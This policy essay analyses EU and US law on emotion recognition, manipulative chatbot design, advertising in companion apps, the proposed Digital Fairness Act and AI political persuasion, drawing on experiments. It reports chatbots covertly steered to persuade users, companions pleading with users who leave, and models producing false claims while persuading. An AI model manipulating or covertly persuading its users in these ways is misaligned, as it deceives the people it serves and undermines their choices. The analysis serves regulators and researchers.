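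Whether emotion recognition is allowed depends on the setting as much as the technology. A call centre may track its customers' emotions through their voices, but not its employees'. A student can use a language app with emotion recognition at home, but a university may not require her to use it. The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't justify a system for detecting burnout or depression among its staff by calling it a health measure.

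The Act also treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, which allows systems that warn drowsy drivers to take a break. Software is therefore an emotion recognition system if it infers from the commuter's voice that she is sad, but not if it infers that she is exhausted.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027. Organisations that use emotion recognition must already tell the people exposed to it, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. But the Act's definition covers only systems that use biometric data, so a company whose companion app works out users' moods from their messages doesn't have to tell them.

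Companies that provide chatbots have a separate duty to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception where this is obvious from the circumstances. The duty helps people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, but it would not have helped the man in the example, who knew from the start that he was talking to AI. The Commission accepts that a chatbot labelled as AI can still breach Article 5.

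### Whether the threshold is too high

DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC find the requirement of significant harm somewhat excessive, especially for psychological harm. They conclude that the main difference between the Commission's two examples of companion apps is whether the app creates dependency and addiction that could lead to self-harm or harm to others. In their view, this indirectly permits a certain level of manipulation. They want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms even when there is no physical harm.

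The Act doesn't require physical harm, and the Commission counts psychological harm on its own. But the Commission's main example of a harmful companion app ends in suicidal behaviour, so regulators have little guidance on users who are dependent and miserable but not suicidal. The Commission also excludes loneliness from point (b), although DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC point out that lonely people are among the main targets of companion apps.

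The legal scholar Joshua Krook argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) that the ban is unlikely to prevent harm from prolonged conversations with chatbots. The guidelines list cumulative effects as a factor, so the main difficulty is proving them. A year of conversations may contain thousands of mildly clingy messages, none of them harmful by itself. The damage may become obvious only after it is done, which is a serious weakness in a ban meant to prevent harm.

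The usual reply is that a lower threshold would also cover ordinary advertising and supportive conversation. Perfume advertisements play on insecurity, and a companion chatbot that tells a widower it enjoyed talking to him may well keep him chatting. If that kind of message could lead to the Act's highest fines, cautious companies would make their chatbots cold to everyone, including people who benefit from warmth. The Commission also wants to protect uses that most people would welcome, such as a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit but causes them some temporary stress.

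This reply is right about the risk but overstates it. Even without a harm requirement, a regulator would have to show that a perfume advertisement used a manipulative technique and appreciably impaired people's ability to decide, and would usually fail. But these conditions are vague, so companies would have a hard time predicting what a ban without the harm requirement covered. Significant harm is vague too, but requiring it at least directs regulators towards the worst cases.

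Legislators could keep the high threshold for manipulation in general but ban particular practices whether or not they cause significant harm, as the omnibus did for intimate images. Its new ban applies to a provider if the product is intended to generate such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the product lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar ban on pleading with users who say goodbye would cover the case of the man who lost €20, but not perfume advertisements. However, companies could switch to a tactic the law doesn't name, such as hinting at something left to say.

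## Writing rules for advertising and selling

A chatbot that persuades a million people to waste €20 each probably doesn't breach the AI Act's ban, so regulators would have to rely on the ordinary law of advertising and selling to control it. That law has become more relevant since late 2025, when large chatbot companies began using people's conversations to decide which advertisements to show them.

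### Why advertising changes the incentive

A company that charges a monthly subscription earns the same fee from a user who chats for ten minutes a day as from one who chats for three hours, and the longer conversations use more computing power. It still wants users to renew, but it has no direct reason to prolong a particular conversation. Advertising gives it a reason, because a longer conversation has room for more advertisements and reveals more about what the user might buy.

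Goutbeek argues that advertising brings the incentives that degraded social media to chatbots, whose risks are much harder for users and regulators to detect. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, and a significant share rely on it for emotional support or relationship advice. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* goes further and describes strong commercial incentives to make such services "as addictive and manipulative as possible". That overstates the incentives, because a company loses money if its users feel cheated and leave. But in the experiment on companion apps' farewells, curiosity kept people chatting without making them want to quit, so companies have more incentive to use subtle tactics than crude ones.

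OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States who use the free version or the cheapest subscription. The advertisements would appear below an answer, carry a label and relate to the current conversation. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations, and that it would not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. It also said it would not show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

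Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Somebody who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The change took effect in December 2025, though not at first in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta said its advertising would not use conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

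Both promises exclude sensitive topics but not emotions as such. A commuter who writes that she had an awful day on a noisy train hasn't mentioned her health, so showing her an advertisement for headphones wouldn't break either promise. OpenAI also has to decide when a bad mood becomes a mental health topic, and users can't see where that boundary is.

OpenAI's promise that advertisers will not influence answers is easier to check. Testers could put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT with advertising switched on and off, and count how often it recommends an advertiser's brand. If the brand appears in 20% of answers without advertising, detecting a rise to 23% would take about 2,900 answers from each version. The test is affordable because it needs no human participants, but OpenAI would have to provide the version without advertising.

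### What the experiments measured

Research on personalized advertising began with matching advertisements to personality. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that showed Facebook advertisements to about 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched a person's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. These are relative increases on very low rates. In the extraversion experiment, about three million people saw the advertisements and only a few hundred bought anything. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chose who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the message.

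Language models made personalized messages easy to write. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages for particular personality types, political views and moral values. Across studies with 1,788 people, the matched messages were generally more persuasive than unmatched ones, and a short prompt naming the trait was enough to produce them. The studies tested single messages rather than conversations, and most outcomes were ratings or stated intentions.

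An advertisement inside a chatbot's answer is harder to recognize than a banner beside it. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. They assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and rated the unlabelled replies more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. A company that relies on satisfaction scores would have a reason to make its labels faint. The ratings don't measure how many people would have spent money.

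The best evidence of an effect on choices comes from experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, in which models with a hidden goal changed people's financial choices. These results don't predict how much a labelled advertisement below an ordinary answer would sell.

None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot sells more when it knows that someone is sad or tired. Personality is a stable trait, so matching an advertisement to it requires no information about the person's current mood. An experiment could test the effect of mood by giving shoppers a real budget and randomly assigning whether the chatbot may use signs of their mood to choose and time its offers. Until then, the case for restricting emotional targeting in advertising depends mainly on the principle that companies shouldn't exploit people when they feel low, and on evidence from other kinds of influence.

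### European rules in force

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to every trader that targets EU consumers, including those based outside the EU. Its blacklist names practices that are always unfair, further rules prohibit misleading and aggressive selling, and a general clause covers careless or dishonest practices that materially distort people's decisions. The directive doesn't require significant harm, so it can apply where the AI Act does not.

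It deals well with hidden advertising. If the chatbot recommends headphones to the commuter as a concerned friend would, and conceals that its operator earns a commission, the operator is probably hiding the message's commercial purpose. A clear label removes that objection, but not the objection to the timing of the recommendation.

To be prohibited under the directive, an offer timed to reach a consumer when she is exhausted would have to count as an aggressive practice. The relevant kind is undue influence, which the directive defines as using a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to decide. A gentle suggestion hardly counts as pressure. Whether a trader knowingly exploits a grave misfortune also matters under the directive, but a tiring day is not a grave misfortune.

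The Digital Services Act has stricter rules. The law firm Heuking notes in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that Article 25 already prohibits manipulative interface design. Other articles ban advertisements based on profiling if the profiling uses special-category data or the user is a minor. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict someone's traits, interests or behaviour.

These rules apply only to online platforms, which are services that store information from users and distribute it to the public. A social network clearly qualifies, but a private conversation with a chatbot may not. If an app publishes characters created by its users, that part of its service might qualify. Article 25 also excludes practices that the directive or EU data protection law already covers, so companies and regulators are unsure which law governs a given design.

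### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says in its explanatory memorandum that the existing law predates the data and attention economy. The proposal keeps the old rules and adds a chapter of specific duties, and breaching any of these duties would automatically count as unfair. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

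Sibony and colleagues point out that the changed definition of "transactional decision" in Article 3(3) includes continuing to use a service. This is especially important for chatbots, because a company could break consumer law by manipulating someone into staying for another hour, even if the user buys nothing.

东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the leaked draft, says the Commission estimates benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time people would otherwise lose, and ongoing compliance costs of €678 million a year. It also says the German government doubts that a regulation is necessary and would prefer to amend the existing directives.

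#### Article 10 and the blacklist

Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10(1) would apply to any trader with an online interface, so it would cover a chatbot company whether or not its chatbot counts as a platform.

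The proposal also adds ten digital practices to the blacklist. A regulator would not have to prove that any of them affected a consumer. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists them as they stood in the leaked draft:

- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up
- hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal
- falsely suggesting that there is no alternative
- making false or unfounded claims about a product's availability or popularity
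- showing repeated scarcity warnings during checkout
- preselecting options that add products or quantities
- presenting refusal of an offer as the wrong choice
- constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made
- using confusing double negatives
- showing notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user

Most of these involve buttons, boxes and checkout pages, but a chatbot can do several of them in words. If the commuter declines the headphones and the chatbot tells her that she is neglecting herself, it presents her refusal as the wrong choice. If it brings up the headphones again after every message, it presses her to change her mind. The fake-notification rule less clearly covers a companion app's alert that reads "Luna misses you". The company would argue that Luna is a character the user chose to talk to, and that the character really did send the message.

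A user who says goodbye has chosen to stop using the service, so a chatbot that repeatedly pleads with the user to stay might fall under the list's ban on constant pressure, though a single plea probably wouldn't. The list doesn't include hinting that the chatbot has something left to say, the tactic that kept people longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. To act against it, a regulator would have to use the general prohibition in Article 10(1) and argue that the hint is likely to manipulate people.

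Article 10(3) would let the Commission add practices to the digital part of the blacklist without a new law. This would be useful because companies can change a chatbot's tactics quickly. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also develop offline. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the power is legal, since EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban may well count as an essential element.

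#### Articles 12 and 13 on targeting and prices

Article 12 would forbid any trader to target advertisements using profiles based on special-category data, or to target profiled advertisements at someone it knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. This would extend the limits in the Digital Services Act to businesses that aren't online platforms. Article 13 would forbid personalized prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 5(3) sets the test for whether an adult counts as vulnerable.

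The table applies these rules to the commuter. The answers for the Digital Fairness Act assume that lawmakers adopt it unchanged.

| What the chatbot does | Law in force | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends headphones and hides the commission | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Shows a labelled advertisement because she sounds exhausted | Probably lawful | Outside Article 12; Article 10 might apply |
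| Shows an advertisement because her profile records depression | Restricted by data protection law; banned on online platforms | Banned |
| Charges her more because she sounds exhausted | Lawful in most cases if it discloses that the price is personalized | Banned only if she is vulnerable, the trader knows it and harm is likely |
| Keeps offering the headphones after she refuses | May be an unlawful persistent solicitation | Probably blacklisted |

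Critics stress the gap in the second row. The version of the law preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a more general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban does not appear in Article 12. The omission is odd because the problem was part of the reason for the proposal. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's earlier review of consumer law had named targeting that takes advantage of vulnerabilities as a key problem. The Commission's memorandum says that the proposal answers a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

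Article 12 is only a partial substitute because it protects only certain kinds of data. A record of depression is health data, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted special-category data to include information that reveals someone's health indirectly, so a company could not safely avoid the rule by replacing "depressed" with "sleeps badly and has stopped going out". But loneliness, money worries and ordinary tiredness, which are among the states most useful to a seller, aren't special categories.

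There is a reasonable case for leaving the ban out. Nearly all advertising responds to some want or worry, and a vague ban could make advertisers liable for selling dating apps to single people. The general rules on unfair practices would also still apply. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that a Commission official called personalized advertising a "lawful business model" when the proposal came out. Dachwitz (2026) complains in *Eine verpasste Chance*, an opinion piece for the same German news site, that consumers remain unprotected from online tracking and data trading.

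The think tank CFG proposes a narrower ban that would treat emotion-based personalization as an unfair commercial practice when companies use it for purposes such as keeping users engaged or adjusting prices. But advertisers will say they matched the ad to the conversation, not to the person.

In a chat, the topic of conversation is difficult to separate from facts about the user. A user who writes "I can't sleep because of the trains" is raising a topic and also revealing something about herself. Advertising earplugs to her is a sensible response to the topic, but showing her a loan offer only when she sounds desperate is a response to her emotional state. Article 12 could forbid companies to select or time advertisements using emotional states they infer, while allowing them to respond to product needs that users describe.

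#### Article 17 and the off switch

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. 东方财富网 describes the last category in the leaked draft as AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people interacting. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission published in September 2026, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

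The KIDS Act would ban such features for children. For adults, Article 17 largely requires companies to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave another reason when she presented the proposal. According to Ströbele Romero, she accepted that addictive design can harm adults too, but said many of them like features such as streaks that encourage them to exercise or learn a language. The option to turn the features off would have to be "very visible".

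Critics reply that an off switch leaves the work to the user. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't estimate public opinion. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that the switch will become another "stupid cookie banner" and says that technology companies asked for exactly this approach. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi calls for turning off, by default, features that encourage people to spend time or money.

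The argument about streaks is persuasive for language apps. It is weaker for a general chatbot, whose users mostly came for help with something else and never asked it to act like a friend who needs them. They would lose little if that behavior were off by default. But people install a companion app for the simulated relationship, so turning it off by default would make no sense. Still, someone who wants a companion may not want it to plead when they leave. Lawmakers could require companies to let users have the companion without that pressure.

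The off switch could also weaken the rest of the law. A company whose companion app pleads with a lonely man every night could defend itself by showing that he could have turned the pleading off in the settings. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features under Article 17 might already be unlawful as manipulative design or unfair practices, and wants the text to make clear that an off switch is no defence. One sentence saying that compliance with Article 17 does not make a practice fair would settle this.

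### United States law

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without listing them. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An undisclosed paid recommendation fits this test well, and so does a broken promise. If a company falsely said in public that advertisers did not influence its chatbot's answers, the FTC could act even though no law had required the company to make that statement.

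Unfairness is the more natural argument against an honest but exploitative offer. The statute requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. A million losses of $20 could count as substantial injury in the United States, although the European Commission reads the AI Act as requiring significant harm to each person.

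The other parts of the test are harder to meet. The company would argue that the commuter could easily have avoided the loss by saying no. The FTC might reply that she could not have known the chatbot had chosen that moment because she was exhausted. The 1980 statement also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which makes it difficult to bring a case about users who became attached or miserable but lost no money.

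US regulators have had more success against dark patterns when they can document that the designs cost people money. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The agency could point to particular screens and unwanted charges. A chatbot writes a different sales pitch for every customer, so a similar case would need a large sample of conversations. Under the proposed EU blacklist, regulators wouldn't have to prove injury, whereas the FTC generally has to argue each practice under the broad statutory tests unless a more specific law applies.

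### Barring advertisements from companion chatbots

Goutbeek wants the Digital Fairness Act to address the "structural drivers" of harm, meaning the way companies earn money from chatbots. The most direct measure would be to ban advertising in companion chatbots. Utah already limits advertising in mental health chatbots, which gives lawmakers a precedent for restricting it in some conversations.

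The argument for a complete ban is that labels don't solve the problem. A companion's recommendations influence users because they trust or even love the companion, and the word "sponsored" doesn't change that. Under a ban, regulators would also only have to find an advertisement, rather than prove what the system had inferred about anyone's mood.

But a ban on advertising would leave a strong commercial motive in place, because a companion app can also earn money by selling its own subscriptions, outfits for the character or longer conversations. A character's plea to upgrade may be more manipulative than an advertisement for shoes. A useful ban would have to cover the companion's promotion of its own paid features, or at least forbid the character itself to ask for money. The company could still list its prices on an ordinary page outside the conversation.

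It would probably also raise the price of companions for people who can't afford a subscription, some of whom may be lonely and get comfort from the service. No one has measured how much companions' recommendations cost the people who follow them, so it is uncertain whether this harm outweighs the protection.

American lawmakers would also face a constitutional objection, because a restriction on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. A state could more easily defend a rule limited to offers that a companion makes in its own voice, or that use what a user has confided, than a ban on all advertising in the app. It would also need evidence that such offers harm people, but existing experiments on commercial persuasion have not tested companions that users have known for months.

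## Writing rules for political persuasion

A US state faces a much stricter constitutional test when it restricts a companion chatbot that campaigns for a candidate than when it restricts one that sells something. Researchers have also run far larger trials of political persuasion than of selling, and these suggest that chatbots change political opinions mainly by making factual claims, not by appealing to people's emotions.

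### How far chatbots move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

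Conversations with an AI model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a shift of 9.4 points would shrink to between 3.4 and 3.9 points.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether AI models could change voters' opinions of candidates in real elections. A model argued for one of the two leading candidates over three to five exchanges. In a trial with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the models moved the other side's voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about both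 candidates. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

AI is more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Text probably favours AI because it can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the finding from opinions to behaviour, although Akbulut and colleagues found little effect on donations.

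### Facts, emotional appeals and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two techniques that rely more on psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

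The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot. This figure compares versions with each other, so it doesn't measure how much of the opinion change came from facts.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but when Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not persuade more people. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce more than 20 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

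Lin and colleagues also found that the models relied on facts and evidence, and that those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out in a commentary on the research that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

Personal data made little difference in the UK experiments. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also used details such as age, gender and party. Using this information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

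A smaller trial seems to contradict this. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic personal information about the participant. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human opponent without it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the figure as the gain from personalization, but the figure also includes the effect of replacing a human with an AI. The difference also sounds larger in odds than in probabilities. If two opponents start level at 50%, odds that are 81.2% higher give the better one a 64% chance of being the more persuasive.

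None of these trials gave the model information about people's moods. The closest test is the small headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, which did not select people in distress. We can infer little about mood from the weak effect of demographic data, because a voter's age and party don't change with their mood. Appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, but the researchers did not time these appeals for moments when people were frightened.

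A law against emotional manipulation would therefore miss most of the political influence that researchers have measured. A chatbot that gives a voter 20 claims, six of them false, may deceive her without exploiting her emotions. The case for restricting emotional targeting in politics, as in advertising, rests mainly on principle.

### Why a campaign would probably achieve less

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. A voter at home may never start the conversation, and can close the app if she does. The other side's chatbots and advertisements may also cancel some of the effect. Much of the effect will have faded by the time she votes unless a campaign reaches her shortly beforehand.

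In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an app similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who all used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

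| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the share supporting the chatbot's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden version rarely had a chance to mention basic income. Only a third of users had seen the subject in the first five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even with these additions, the hidden version mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it is easy to bring up. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

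The rarity of the chatbot's arguments doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received them. Passing remarks evidently persuade much less than a debate does. The hidden arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation where they appeared, compared with 212 in the open debate.

Timing may explain part of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the hidden version's when some of its arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the hidden version's effect was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

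Users also rated the hidden version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to persuade more aggressively and risk losing customers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the public noticed quickly.

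Velez and colleagues caution that an effect as small as the one they found could still matter in a close election. If 30% of voters used the same chatbot and it moved one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, the first candidate would lose 0.3 percentage points and the second would gain 0.3, changing the margin by 0.6 points. Smaller margins have decided control of legislatures and presidencies, although voters' choice of candidate is probably harder to change than their views on basic income. A company could also train its model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, but the experiment didn't test the effect of such training.

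### Advertisements and chatbots in the 2026 midterms

AI-made advertisements and persuasive chatbots raise different problems. An advertisement, even one with a fabricated video of a candidate, shows many people the same thing, so journalists and opponents can find and answer it. A chatbot composes a new argument for each voter and can respond to their objections. The trials above are mostly about chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how many votes AI-made advertisements changed.

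Americans rarely talked to chatbots about the midterms. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On Velez and colleagues' own app, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

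Campaigns can start the conversation themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* refers to reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to exchange text messages with voters. These exchanges are closer to the laboratory trials than conversations with a general chatbot are, because they are about politics from the start. But unlike the trial participants, the recipients aren't paid to reply.

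AI companies set some limits of their own. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's ban was similarly broad until September 2025, when the company narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Companies can adopt such rules without meeting the constitutional tests that apply to governments, but the rules bind only their own customers. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose the most persuasive of its possible replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with modest resources could do the same, and OpenAI's policies would not apply to it.

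### The European Union's advertising rules

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It focuses on labels, records and personal data, and explicitly does not regulate the content of advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, advertisers must disclose who paid, how much, and whether they used targeting. For targeted online advertisements, they must also disclose whether AI was used to choose the audience.

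Article 18 allows campaigns to target online advertisements using personal data only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit consent specifically for political advertising. It bans profiling based on special-category data, which includes political opinions, even if the person consents. It also bans using personal data to target anyone the advertiser knows to be at least a year below voting age.

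The regulation's preamble warns of advertisements sent "at specific moments" to exploit people when they are sensitive to a certain kind of message, which is close to the case of the tired commuter. But Article 18 does not prohibit choosing such a moment. Tiredness and loneliness aren't special-category data, so a party could time its message to a voter's exhaustion if she had agreed to the use of that data. Few people would knowingly agree to this, so the consent requirement is fairly strong protection, provided the party is honest about what it infers when it asks.

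The definition of political advertising includes messages that a party produces in-house, so a party's own chatbot can fall under the regulation even if nobody pays to advertise it. It is less clear whether it covers an AI company that secretly steers its chatbot towards a candidate on its own initiative. To be covered, the replies would have to be designed to influence the vote, and a regulator would probably need the system prompt or training records to show that.

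The regulation's most visible effect is that the largest platforms have withdrawn from political advertising in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements there, according to an opinion piece in Euronews (2025). Meta followed in October 2025, and its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" as the reason.

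The withdrawal has not kept political advertisements off Meta's platforms. *The Houdini ads*, from the European fact-checking and research network EDMO, describes how the Hungarian group NEM ran 94 advertisements for nine AI-generated videos between October 2025 and February 2026. One widely promoted fake showed a man in a straitjacket, speaking incoherently. Meta labelled 89 of the advertisements as political, but only after NEM had spent at least €148,000. The most popular video got 28 million views, while comparable videos without paid promotion got between 14,000 and 57,000. *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that politicians' advertisements were still appearing in Ireland in September 2026.

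Critics think the targeting rules went too far. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, argues that platforms would probably have stayed if the law had only required transparency and identity checks for advertisers. It notes that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms before Germany's 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Losing paid advertising therefore hurt the AfD's opponents more. This is a serious drawback, but it came from the platforms' decision to leave, and it doesn't show that voters are better off when campaigns can profile them.

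Transparency is also incomplete. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis of 65 campaigns in a recent Dutch election. Only 43 of them reported even which media were involved. The EU opened a public database of online political advertisements in October 2026, but it is a pilot and using it is voluntary for now, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

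### High-risk systems and election guidelines

The AI Act's ban on manipulation also applies to politics, but a lost vote doesn't easily meet its requirement of significant harm. The Act also classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The category excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software that plans a candidate's travel. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the omnibus also delays these duties until 2 December 2027.

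A party's chatbot for persuading voters clearly belongs in this category. A general chatbot probably doesn't, even if millions of people ask it about politics, because its provider intends it for other things. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) concludes that it is very difficult to bring any AI application into the category and that the Act doesn't protect elections well enough.

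The Digital Services Act partly fills the gap by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to reduce risks to elections. In November 2026 the Commission consulted on new draft guidelines for doing this, with a focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026).

| What a campaign or company does | EU | United States |
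|---|---|---|
| A party's chatbot argues openly for its candidate | Lawful with the required labels; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Lawful |
| A party targets a voter online using a profile of her political opinions | Banned, even with her consent | Generally lawful |
| A party times an online advertisement to her exhaustion | Lawful only with data collected from her and her explicit consent | Generally lawful |
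| A campaign publishes a fake video of an opponent | The AI Act requires disclosure | Depends on the state |
| An AI company secretly steers its chatbot towards a candidate | Unclear | Probably lawful unless it breaks campaign finance law or deceives consumers |

### What American courts have struck down

More than two dozen US states have passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Most require a label, and some prohibit certain deepfakes close to an election. These laws would do little about a persuasive chatbot. California's AB 2839, for example, covered only audio and visual media that seemed authentic, so a chatbot could invent a candidate's voting record in text without breaking it.

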